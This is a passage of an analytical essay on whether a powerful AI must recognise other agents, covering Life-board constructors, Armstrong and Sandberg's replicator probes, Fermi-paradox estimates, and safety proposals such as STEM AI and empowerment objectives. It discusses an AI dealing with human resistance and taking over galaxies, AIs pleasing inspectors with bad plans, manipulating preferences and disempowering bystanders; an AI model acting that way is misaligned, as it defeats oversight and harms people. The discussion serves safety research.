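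The hypothesis seems plausible because machines in Life are fragile. Changing a single cell breaks most of them, and a large machine can move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else. Anything that leaves the corner will run into debris its designer never saw.

One commenter objected that this debris is highly predictable, because a random board should mostly settle into stable or repeating patterns and looks statistically the same everywhere. If any method of clearing the debris works, it will work all over the board, so the designer can build it into the corner as a fixed routine that takes no intelligence to carry out, though inventing it might take a great deal. Another commenter sketched a wall of moving patterns that sweeps the board, followed by crude self-copying machines that keep track of their position and switch on or off to form the face.

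Flint replied that matter in the real universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet a small device that rearranged it would seem to need something like an AI. He also accepted that trees and bacteria belong with AIs because they start small and reshape their surroundings. That makes the hypothesis easier to defend but much less interesting for this question. Bacteria don't recognise anybody, so if they count as AI-like, other AI-like patterns might not recognise anybody either.

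People who build Life patterns have since worked on the clearing problem. After experiments in October 2021, one of them, Dave Greene, reported that they had not entirely proven that random debris could be cleared, but that this looked much more likely than it had a year earlier. He didn't expect the method to be foolproof, but thought it could let a very slow smiley-face constructor succeed more than 99% of the time. This favours the objection, although the design was unfinished.

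The random part of the board very probably holds no rival, and neither the problem nor Greene's estimate depends on there being one. If each cell is equally likely to be on or off, a particular pattern of *k* cells appears in a given place with probability 1/2ᵏ, and the board has 10⁶⁰, or about 2¹⁹⁹, places. A particular 14 by 14 pattern should turn up about ten times, but a particular 15 by 15 pattern has about one chance in 50 million of appearing anywhere. A rival that needed a 1,000 by 1,000 pattern would almost certainly be absent, even if a great many designs would work, unless a much smaller seed could grow into one.

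If someone could place a rival elsewhere on the board, no starting pattern in one corner could guarantee the picture. Suppose the opposite corner holds the same pattern rotated 180 degrees and the rest of the board is empty. The whole board is then unchanged by a 180-degree rotation, and the rules preserve that symmetry, so it can never show an upright face. Flint therefore required success on only 99% of random boards, which in effect treats a capable rival as one of the rare cases where failure is allowed.

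A rival would also change what the pattern has to do because, unlike debris, it could learn a sweeper's route and fire a few stray cells into its path. The commenter who had called the debris predictable thought that a pattern might still beat more intelligent rivals if its designer had built in solutions to hard problems of military strategy. Flint asked on what basis anyone could then call the losers more intelligent. Even if the pattern never recognised its opponents, its designer would have had to anticipate them, as a chess engine's designers do.

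### From one planet to billions of galaxies

Clearing debris in Life uses no energy, because Life has no energy. A real AI would need a great deal of energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy they could ever reach. It assumes that technology can eventually do whatever nature does, and that machines can take over any task people can perform.

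A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers the first mines, which throw material into orbit. Factories there turn it into more solar collectors, which beam power back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to process each load of material, and assumed that a third of the sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts material, and that half of the planet is suitable for collectors. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work speeds up and all of Mercury is used up in about 31 years, most of it in the last four. The collectors then form a Dyson swarm, a cloud around the Sun that captures much of its output.

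The swarm powers electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, which copies itself on arrival, and a rocket for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg took 30 grams as a reasonable mass for a replicator, including its AI and manipulator arms, since a one-gram acorn can build a tree that makes more acorns. They used 500 tonnes as an upper limit, based on a conservative design from 1980.

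Stopping is the difficult part. A rocket that shrinks from mass *m*₀ to mass *m*₁ as it burns its fuel can change its speed by

*c* × tanh[*w* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)]

where *c* is the speed of light and *w* depends on the fuel. For nuclear fission, *w* is about 0.04. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light then takes a probe of about 31 tonnes, and stopping it from 80% takes one of about 32 million tonnes. Faster probes therefore need better fuels, but they also reach more galaxies.

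| Fuel for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes sent to each | Time for the swarm to power every launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would use about 900 to 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short compared with the journey. On arrival, each replicator takes a planet apart, builds a swarm of its own and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star.

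A probe's speed affects how many galaxies it can reach because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and distant galaxies recede too fast for a probe ever to catch them. For a probe leaving Earth now at 99% of light speed, the reachable universe contains about 4 billion of the roughly 170 billion bright galaxies in the observable universe, and a probe leaving later could reach fewer.

Armstrong and Sandberg named the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits a probe like a grenade. To expect one survivor, the sender needs

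e^(*dAρ*)

probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains in a given volume. This comes to about 31 for the farthest galaxies, which they rounded up to 40. If dangerous dust were ten times denser, the exponent would be ten times larger, and one of those galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes. They accepted that even leaving the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would then become problematic.

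The plan so far doesn't require anyone to recognise an agent. The machines have to distinguish iron from silicate and avoid dust, and each replicator has to find a star with planets. But whoever carries out the plan must already control Mercury and a good deal of industry. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that humanity wanted to carry out the plan, so their calculation applies to an AI only after the AI has dealt with human resistance on Earth.

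### Estimates of who else is out there

The observable universe contains an enormous number of stars, and astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life around any of them. This puzzle, the Fermi paradox, usually begins with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way by multiplying seven factors:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

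They are the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the shares of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology, and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that this creates the paradox by hiding how little anyone knows. In their toy example, nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Guessing 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing intelligent life. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%,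 because several factors could be small at once, a possibility that the single guesses leave out.

The real uncertainty is much wider, particularly about how often life begins. Sandberg and his co-authors gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Their average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. They put the probability that humanity is alone at 52% for the Milky Way and 38% for the observable universe.

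They then accounted for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. Failed searches for radio signals from nearby stars hardly changed the result, but the fact that apparently no one has settled the galaxy changed it a lot. Depending on which evidence they used, the probability that we are alone rose to between 53% and 99.6% for the Milky Way and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe.

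The exact percentages depend on a judgement about how uncertain to be, but the broad conclusion is less sensitive to it. Even with the most optimistic published values for every factor except the origin of life, the estimated chance of being alone in the observable universe is 32%. The reachable universe is a small part of the observable universe, so it is at least as likely to be empty. A rival could come from outside the reachable universe, because two rivals that start expanding at the same time and speed can meet from twice the distance either could travel alone. The region a rival could come from therefore has eight times the volume of the reachable universe, but it still contains only about a fifth of the bright galaxies in the observable universe.

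Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, reached a different picture by starting from the date. They assumed that life has to pass several "hard steps" to reach humanity's level, each of which takes far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *T* is then proportional to

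*T*ⁿ

If advanced life takes six steps to evolve, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer is a million times as likely to produce it. About 95% of stars live longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times as long, so most advanced life should appear in the far future, and humanity looks strangely early.

Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others like us from arising there. If these civilisations will soon fill the universe, any life that arises in an empty region has to do so early, before they arrive.

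The model has three numbers to estimate. Hanson and colleagues based the first, the power *n*, on the number of hard steps. If *e* hard steps occur during Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years, the average gap between them is 5.4/(*e* + 1) billion years. The roughly 1.1 billion years that complex life has left suggests about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life first appeared suggests about twelve. They used six as a middle value. To estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations arise, they treated today's date as a typical one for a civilisation to begin expanding.

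The third number is the speed of expansion. Hanson and colleagues concluded that expanding civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible and nobody sees any. If a civilisation started expanding a billion light years away, its light would reach us after a billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. At half the speed of light, its frontier would arrive after two billion years, so people here could watch it coming for a billion years. At 99% of the speed of light, they could watch it for only about ten million.

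On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and each civilisation would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. An AI in such a universe would get well under 1% of the space it could take if there were no other civilisations.

Critics have questioned both the hard steps and the conclusions drawn from them. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) proposed that there may be no hard steps. Humans could have appeared late because Earth's surface wasn't suitable earlier for them or for some of the stages that led to them. They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, but if they are right, there is no basis for the power *n*, and life like ours is more probable than the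 model implies.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) argues that a mostly full universe with an empty region around Earth would be in tension with the Cosmological Principle, which holds that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. It adds that astronomers could in principle check for such a universe by looking for distant engineered galaxies.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is evidence against conspicuous civilisations but doesn't rule out quiet machines. Hanson and colleagues also allow that expanding civilisations might make only subtle changes, and say that we then couldn't tell from the sky how fast they expand. Armstrong and Sandberg think taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

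*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) leaves out the hard steps and most other assumptions about behaviour. In its model, expanders, meaning anything that spreads, arise at random at a constant rate per galaxy and move outwards at a constant speed. If they can begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, about one per million galaxies is enough to have filled half the universe by today. At nearly the speed of light, one per billion galaxies is enough, because an expander moving ten times faster covers a thousand times the volume. The calculation implies that expanders are either extraordinarily rare or already in control of much of the universe, but it doesn't show how often they arise.

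Sandberg and colleagues' approach seems the safer starting point, because it doesn't rely on aliens to explain why humanity is early. But it gives a probability of 39% to 85% that we are alone in the observable universe, and that range is far too wide for an AI to launch its probes confident that they will meet nobody.

### Empty space, microbes and rivals

If the reachable universe is empty, an AI that has already dealt with humanity has nobody left to identify, except perhaps its own copies, and looking for agents would only waste its time. In a galaxy with 250 billion stars, like the Milky Way, a test that wrongly classified one lifeless system in a billion as inhabited would produce about 250 false alarms, and the AI might send a needless expedition in response to each. An empty universe would be like Flint's board without a rival, and a fixed routine might be enough to fill it.

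A universe with only simple life is nearly as easy to control. Microbes can evolve resistance to a poison, but they can't work out what a probe is for and plan against it. Armstrong and Sandberg's replicators would typically land on asteroids and might never encounter any microbes. If microbes did clog a machine, the AI could change the material, as it would to prevent rust. It would need to understand their chemistry but not decide whether they are agents.

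Simple life could become a problem if the AI left it alone for long enough. Earth produced a technological species about 4.5 billion years after it formed, and some other planet may be close to doing the same. An AI that takes every planet apart has no need to watch for this. One that uses only asteroids might not notice a new civilisation until that civilisation started building rockets. Even then, the AI would have the resources of a whole galaxy, so understanding the newcomers would matter much less. Armstrong and Sandberg expected an expander to overlook very few civilisations, because putting probes everywhere takes so few resources.

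Rival expanders are different because they may be as capable as the AI, or more capable if they started earlier. Recognising them would still matter little at first. Every delay puts more galaxies out of reach, so an AI that wants as many as possible should launch quickly whether it has rivals or not. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that even civilisations with no use for the universe might take it to stop others from doing so, but an AI that wanted the resources for itself would launch just as early without thinking about rivals.

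An AI that can't recognise other agents could lose resources at its frontier. Suppose its probes stop reporting back from one part of the sky. Dust would destroy more of them the farther they went, so losses should rise smoothly with distance. If nearly all the probes survive up to a certain distance and none beyond it, something other than dust is probably responsible. The AI could learn to stop sending probes there without identifying the cause. That would work if the cause were a rival that also stopped advancing, but a rival that kept going would soon be taking galaxies the AI already held.

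Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether two expanders that meet would fight or keep a peaceful border. An AI that can't recognise a rival might lose only some territory at the edge if a galaxy is easy to defend, but it might lose everything if attackers have the advantage. It also couldn't bargain, since a border agreement requires some idea of who is on the other side and what they would accept. A minimax strategy, which limits the AI's worst possible loss, wouldn't solve this, because the AI would need a complete list of what a civilisation from another galaxy could do.

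There is some evidence that replicators could survive without recognising an enemy. Astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations might build machines to hunt other civilisations' probes. Kipping cites a 2019 study by Duncan Forgan, which found that these hunters would not generally reduce the number of probes much. But survival alone would not give the probes control of a galaxy.

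A distant rival would usually give some warning, if the AI knew what to look for. An expander that starts a billion light years away and travels at 80% of the speed of light would be visible for about 250 million years before it arrived. But a quiet one might look like ordinary stars until then, just as the work of a saboteur who cuts power lines only during storms looks like storm damage. The AI could lose a galaxy before it noticed anything.

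### An AI's own distant copies

Even in an otherwise empty universe, an AI that spread by copying itself might end up surrounded by agents it had made. A message to the Andromeda galaxy takes about 2.5 million years to arrive, so getting a reply takes about 5 million. Each copy therefore has to make its own decisions, and the others can find out about them only long afterwards. The expansion of the universe will eventually cut off the most distant copies.

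Copies that run their own galaxies for millions of years could develop different goals. A fault might alter one copy's goal, or a rival might capture another and send messages in its name. If the AI at home received a request for energy from Andromeda, it would have to judge whether the sender still shared its goal. This is much like judging a stranger, except that the AI knows what its copy was like when it left.

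Hanson and colleagues think it is difficult to coordinate over such distances. They expect uncoordinated local decisions to add up to steady expansion, with the fastest expanders taking the most territory. If so, natural selection would act on the AI's copies. Over time, copies that cared slightly more about spreading than about the original goal would leave more descendants, and the AI's successors would come to compete with it.

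Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes this less likely. In earlier accounts of space settlement, each colony founded the next, over many generations. In their design, probes go straight from home to every galaxy, and from there to every star. At one extreme, only two steps separate the original from its last descendants, which leaves little time for selection. Armstrong and Sandberg also pointed out that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming, and that the programming could remain unchangeable.

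Exact copying looks achievable. Suppose a replicator's program is 10¹⁵ bits long and each stored bit has one chance in 10¹² of flipping during the journey. If the replicator carries three copies and takes the majority vote on each bit, the chance of any error in the program is about 3 in a billion, so roughly 12 of 4 billion replicators would arrive with a faulty program. With five copies, the expected number falls to far less than one. This assumes that errors occur independently in each copy, but a burst of radiation might corrupt several copies at once.

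Identical programs don't ensure identical behaviour, though. Two copies that learn from experience will learn different things in different galaxies and may disagree about what their shared goal requires. To prevent this, the AI could send programs that don't learn, or that learn about rocks and stars but can't change their goals. It could also prevent likely conflicts by assigning each probe its own galaxy before launch and instructing it never to take another probe's.

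Such copies wouldn't need to recognise one another as agents. If the goal doesn't require cooperation, each could follow its instructions without contacting the others. They could fill every galaxy with the same kind of machine this way, but moving matter from many galaxies to one place would require each copy to rely on what the others were doing.

A fixed program is most dangerous to its owner when the owner has rivals. A program learned to beat DORA at Diplomacy once DORA was frozen, and an alien civilisation that captured one replicator could likewise study it for as long as it liked. Any weakness it found would be shared by the copies in all 4 billion galaxies. A copy that could change its methods in response would be harder to exploit, but also harder for the other copies to predict.

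The AI might control its copies using what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes", which stay in every galaxy to prevent unauthorised changes. Armstrong and Sandberg were considering a civilisation that wants to stop its own dissidents from escaping. A group that leaves fast enough, in a direction that nobody notices in time, can get so far ahead that the expansion of the universe prevents anyone from catching it. A faulty copy could escape the same way, so the probes would have to be in place beforehand.

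A police probe could simply destroy any machine that lacks the right code. It wouldn't need to know whether the machine belonged to a faulty copy or an alien, or whether anything was directing it. But a faulty copy would probably have the right code, and a clever alien might steal it. In either case, the probe would have to judge the machine by its actions and their apparent purpose.

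## Two safety proposals that depend on the answer

A police probe that judges machines by their apparent purpose has to understand agents. For AI on Earth, researchers have proposed two approaches. One is to build an AI that understands people too poorly to manipulate them. The other is to build one that understands agents well and uses that understanding to protect them. Both proposals depend partly on how much a powerful AI has to know about agents.

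### Building AI that knows little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant argued for keeping an AI ignorant of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean any part of an AI that predicts or imitates people, especially one that predicts what people approve of. Much AI safety research relies on such models because it is hard to write down exactly what people want.

One of their worries is that human models make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and inspectors approve the plan because it looks good. If the AI knows nothing about inspectors, a plan that looks good usually is good, but an AI that can predict what inspectors like may produce a plan that looks good only because it matches their preferences.

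Suppose half of an AI's plans are bad, and inspectors approve every good plan and 5% of the bad ones. About 95% of the approved plans will be good. If the AI learns to please the inspectors so well that 60% of its bad plans pass, only 62.5% of the approved plans will be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so a high mark is no longer strong evidence of knowledge. An AI without human models has a milder form of the problem, because designers who keep adjusting it until a plan passes inspection may select for plans that fool them.

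Human models could also make programmers' mistakes more dangerous. If a bug made an AI pursue the opposite of its intended goal, an AI that solves abstract puzzles might merely fail at them, but one that models what people value might pursue what they hate. OpenAI reported a small real case in which a bug reversed the reward while researchers were training a language model on human ratings. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

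Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with an accurate model of people needs only a small change to start manipulating them. They also share Yudkowsky's worry about harming simulated people.

They admit that an AI without human models might be hard to use well. It might prove theorems or build materials atom by atom, but giving people such a powerful tool doesn't ensure a good future. Designers would have to specify each task without relying on the AI to guess what they meant, and such specifications usually leave something out. Some tasks may also be easiest to do by copying how people think.

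Even an abstract task contains some information about whoever set it. One commenter thought that almost every useful concept is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Another replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as manipulation, rather than to remove every trace of humanity. That seems right. An AI that knows how wide a train seat should be has learned something about people, but that knowledge wouldn't help it deceive them.

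### STEM AI

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of this idea called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in those subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else.

Hubinger thought that such an AI could be very valuable, since it could cure major illnesses or create new industries by solving purely technical problems. It might give its owners a large enough lead over competitors to invest heavily in making other AIs safe. AI had already made progress in proving theorems and predicting how proteins fold.

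But he expected the most capable STEM AIs to have goals that conflict with people's. Restricting an AI to technical subjects wouldn't be enough to prevent harm, because it might build another AI that thinks about everything else. The developers would also have to check that it wasn't optimising for anything, or that its only goal was the immediate task.

A STEM AI would also do little to help make other AIs safe, because that work involves thinking about people, and the technology it invented might make dangerous AIs easier to build.

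### Less manipulation, less oversight

Garrabrant discussed these ideas in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. By then his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether an AI thinking about people is trying to help or manipulate them. For example, if an AI that designs batteries starts to represent what its operator believes, the overseers know that something is wrong. They can't treat this as a warning sign in an AI that gives medical advice, because it has to represent its patients' beliefs all the time.

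The drawback is that people would have less influence over how the AI thinks. In some training methods, people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its answers, and their judgements carry information about the people who make them. Shah said he hadn't appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed that such feedback might increase the amount of information about people in a physics AI tenfold, though he said he had made the number up. In a sales AI, which has to know a lot about people anyway, it might add 1%.

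Without that feedback, an AI would have to rely largely on trial and error to discover how to reason. It might then reason in ways people find alien and hard to follow. Garrabrant considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation and didn't claim to know which was greater.

Shah thought a STEM AI would be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, because it would know too little about them to plan a successful betrayal. He was far more afraid of a much smarter one. If it had goals, it might seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, and it could then learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on such systems forever, and saw them as a way to postpone the problem.

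### Whether useful power needs models of minds

The plan works only if an AI can do important technical work without modelling minds. Garrabrant thought three claims were plausible enough to investigate: such an AI could be built, it would be safer, and its work would be enough to protect the world from dangerous AI. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each claim, and thought training with human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as this plan.

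An audience member suggested that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have used them to gain a strategic advantage. Shah thought this would be hard for anyone who wasn't already a major power, and another participant couldn't see how to take over the world with nuclear weapons without enormous destruction. In any case, a STEM AI, like the behaviorist genie, would leave its operators to deal with people.

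The proposal therefore works best if technical ability is enough for the operators to succeed but not enough for the AI to take control by itself. With a large enough technical lead, an AI ignorant of people could still overpower everyone, though it would be worse at persuading them not to resist.

An AI might also learn about agents without learning about humans. One questioner pointed out that an AI studying decision theory could conclude that some agent was running it and attack that agent, whoever it was. Garrabrant thought it was less dangerous for an AI to think about agents in general than about people, but still dangerous. He also worried that an AI might have to think about agents to do anything very powerful, which would rule out many plans of this kind.

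Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. The leading general-purpose systems have since learned mostly from human writing, and Andreas argued that learning from such text rewards a system for modelling the people who wrote it.

Removing novels and psychology textbooks from the training data wouldn't fully solve this. Mathematics textbooks spend the most time on what students find hard, and code comments often warn the next programmer about likely mistakes. An AI trained only on simulated physics would avoid this problem, but it would also lose almost everything people have written about physics. In the 2021 conversation, Shah predicted that learning to reason from people would usually beat discovering it from scratch, because it is much easier. The success of language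 models since then suggests that he was right, at least about what developers would choose.

### Measuring what people can do

An AI that understands agents could instead try to preserve or increase what they can do. To do this, it needs some measure of how much a person can do. One candidate is empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition, which in simplified form is

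empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*a*; *s*)

where *a* is an action or a series of actions, *s* is the state that follows, and *I* is the information that each carries about the other. The maximum is over every possible set of probabilities *p* for choosing the actions.

Suppose a woman stands in a hall with four doors that lead to four different rooms. Her choice of door determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the doors lead to the same room, her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If she is instead in a faulty lift that takes her to a random room whichever button she presses, she can still end up in any of the four rooms, but her empowerment is zero.

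An AI can unlock a door for someone without knowing what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses this idea to train assistants that increase a person's influence over what happens, without a model of the person's goals.

Such assistants often use a version called effective empowerment, which measures the information carried by the actions a person is likely to take rather than by the best possible choice of actions. This is easier to calculate, but if the woman always uses the same door, her effective empowerment is zero even though the other three are unlocked. An AI could increase it by making her less predictable, which she might not want.

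Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the standard measure doesn't clearly reflect whether people can reach their goals. They start with a wide range of goals that a person might have. For each goal, *C* is the probability that the person would achieve it, reduced if it would take a long time. With their preferred setting, the person's power is

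*I* = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all the goals)

If each of the woman's four possible goals is to reach a different room, and she can reach any of them immediately and with certainty, her power is again 2 bits. If she has only an even chance of reaching the room she chooses, her power is log₂ (4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. Squaring *C* makes a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones.

For a group, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual values as

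*P* = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all the people)

where a higher *ξ* gives more weight to people with little power. With *ξ* at 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1, but if one has 4 bits and the other has none, they score about −0.09. The AI would therefore avoid empowering one person at another's expense.

Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI pursuing a long-term version of this objective would tend to accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They leave the experiments to a companion paper. They assume that the AI has a list of the humans and a model of how they would behave given their goals, so it doesn't have to identify anyone itself. Formal tests for agents might supply the list, but anyone the tests missed would be left out of the sum.

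### A programming assistant

Ellis and colleagues trained a programming assistant called Empower to finish the obvious part of a program and then stop, so that the programmer makes the important decisions. Programmers often accept a long suggestion from an AI and then spend time fixing the part it got wrong.

To train the assistant, the researchers had a language model estimate how predictable the next section of a partly written program was. They taught the assistant to write the longest section whose estimated probability stayed above a threshold. They reasoned that an action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about which action it will be. Completely predictable text therefore has no effective empowerment, and a person loses little by letting the assistant write it.

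Eighteen people tried Empower and a standard assistant without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more. The participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333. The participants worked on short competition problems, so the results may not apply to ordinary software.

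Predictable actions can still be important, however. Ellis and his co-authors suggest that future assistants could work out when a person would predictably take an action and take it for them. That would be convenient for closing a bracket in a program. But someone who has voted for the same party for 40 years is also very predictable, and would lose something important if an AI cast their vote.

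They also acknowledge that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would make it seek power in general. The measure applies equally to people and machines, so an AI that can calculate how much control a power station's managers have can also calculate how much it would gain by replacing them.

### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers its user may reduce what other people can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated grid of 25 squares containing a user, a bystander, an assistant, and boxes that blocked the way. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target, which moved whenever they reached it. In one version, the assistant tried to maximise the user's effective empowerment. In the other, it inferred the user's goal and helped the user reach it.

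The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They counted how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random would have.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment when the assistant pursued the user's inferred goal |
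|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant sat on the bystander's target. In one where the bystander started trapped in a corner, the assistant didn't move the box blocking the exit, because moving it wouldn't help the user.

The difference between the assistants was greatest when they could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and her co-authors suggest that the assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way, and that freezing the bystander removed it. The other assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

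If the explanation is right, an AI can infer one agent's goals while treating another agent as an obstacle, even when both follow the same kind of plan. The assistant that did less harm modelled the bystander as moving at random, even though the bystander had a target, so it didn't understand the bystander any better.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts in which the user-only version had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer targets. The worlds were tiny, and the bystander never learned to resist, whereas people probably would.

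### When an AI changes what people want

An AI can also reduce people's options without obstructing anyone. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that it isn't enough for an AI to do what people intend, because it can influence their intentions. It might find it easier to simplify what people want than to satisfy complicated wants. They propose that designers make preserving human agency a separate objective, alongside the AI's task.

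They illustrated the danger by simulating a person who repeatedly chose among four options that were equally good in the long run. The person's valuation of each option drifted at random, and over 10,000 choices the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended the option it expected to be most valuable and slightly raised that option's value each time. The AI's influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random drift, but the person eventually chose the same option almost every time.

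Small pushes in one direction can matter because they add up, while random changes partly cancel out. After 10,000 steps, pushes of 0.005 add up to 50, while random steps of size 1 typically leave a value about 100 away from where it began. A push 200 times smaller than each random step can therefore end up having half as large an effect. Mitelut and his co-authors assumed that recommendations make people value an option more, so their simulation shows what would follow from that effect but doesn't show how strong it is in real life.

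Their definition of agency adds up the value of the goals open to a person, based on how much each goal contributes to the person's well-being and whether the person can achieve it. They worried that a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another, so when a goal loses value, they multiply its new value by a penalty factor.

The formula fails in the worst case, when an action destroys a goal completely. Suppose a person has three goals worth 10 each, and an AI's action changes them to 25, 10 and 2. Without a penalty, the total rises from 30 to 37. With a penalty factor of −5, the goal that fell to 2 counts as −10 and the total is 25, so the AI would avoid the action. But if that goal falls to 0, the penalty is −5 × 0 = 0 and the total is 35, so the AI would prefer destroying the goal to damaging it. Penalising the size of the loss instead would fix this, but the example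 shows how easily an optimiser could exploit a plausible definition.

### From recognising agents to protecting them

In a 2024 online discussion, one participant imagined a more ambitious proposal, a superintelligence that maximises the agency of every intelligent being, including animals. If someone in a field decided to build a house there, the AI would send robots to build it. If somebody else wanted the field left alone, the AI would arrange a negotiation. The participant acknowledged that the AI might not let people sleep, because sleep reduces what they can do, and that it might move everyone into a simulation where it could give each person more control.

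Another participant replied that nobody has solved the problem of finding the agents in a chunk of matter. They also doubted that designers could make a superintelligence want real agency for others, since it might settle for an imitation, such as pictures of agents.

An AI excellent at identifying agents could overcome the first difficulty, but it might not have the goal of protecting the agents it found. Knowing what people want makes an AI better at both helping and defeating them, and its goals determine which it does. A fraudster and a good nurse may both know exactly what an elderly patient fears. A chess engine's search accounts for its opponent's goal, which helps the engine win.

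Designers might still hope to build a goal from the concept of agency that an AI has learned, so that they don't have to define an agent themselves. But an AI that learned the concept by competing for copper would have learned to detect whoever could get in its way, such as a mine owner with good lawyers. It would have little reason to represent a newborn baby or a patient in a coma, who can't resist and need protection most.

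It might also lack the information needed to help the people it did notice. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing people isn't enough to determine what they want.

The concept might also fail once an AI started to maximise it. When an AI uses a concept to make predictions, failed predictions expose errors in the concept. Maximising a score based on the concept provides no such correction, and the AI may search for cases where the score is high for the wrong reason. For example, a prison with 1,024 doors, each leading to a slightly different empty cell, gives its prisoner 10 bits of empowerment, while a house with four doors, leading to the garden, the street, a workshop and a neighbour's kitchen, gives its owner only 2.
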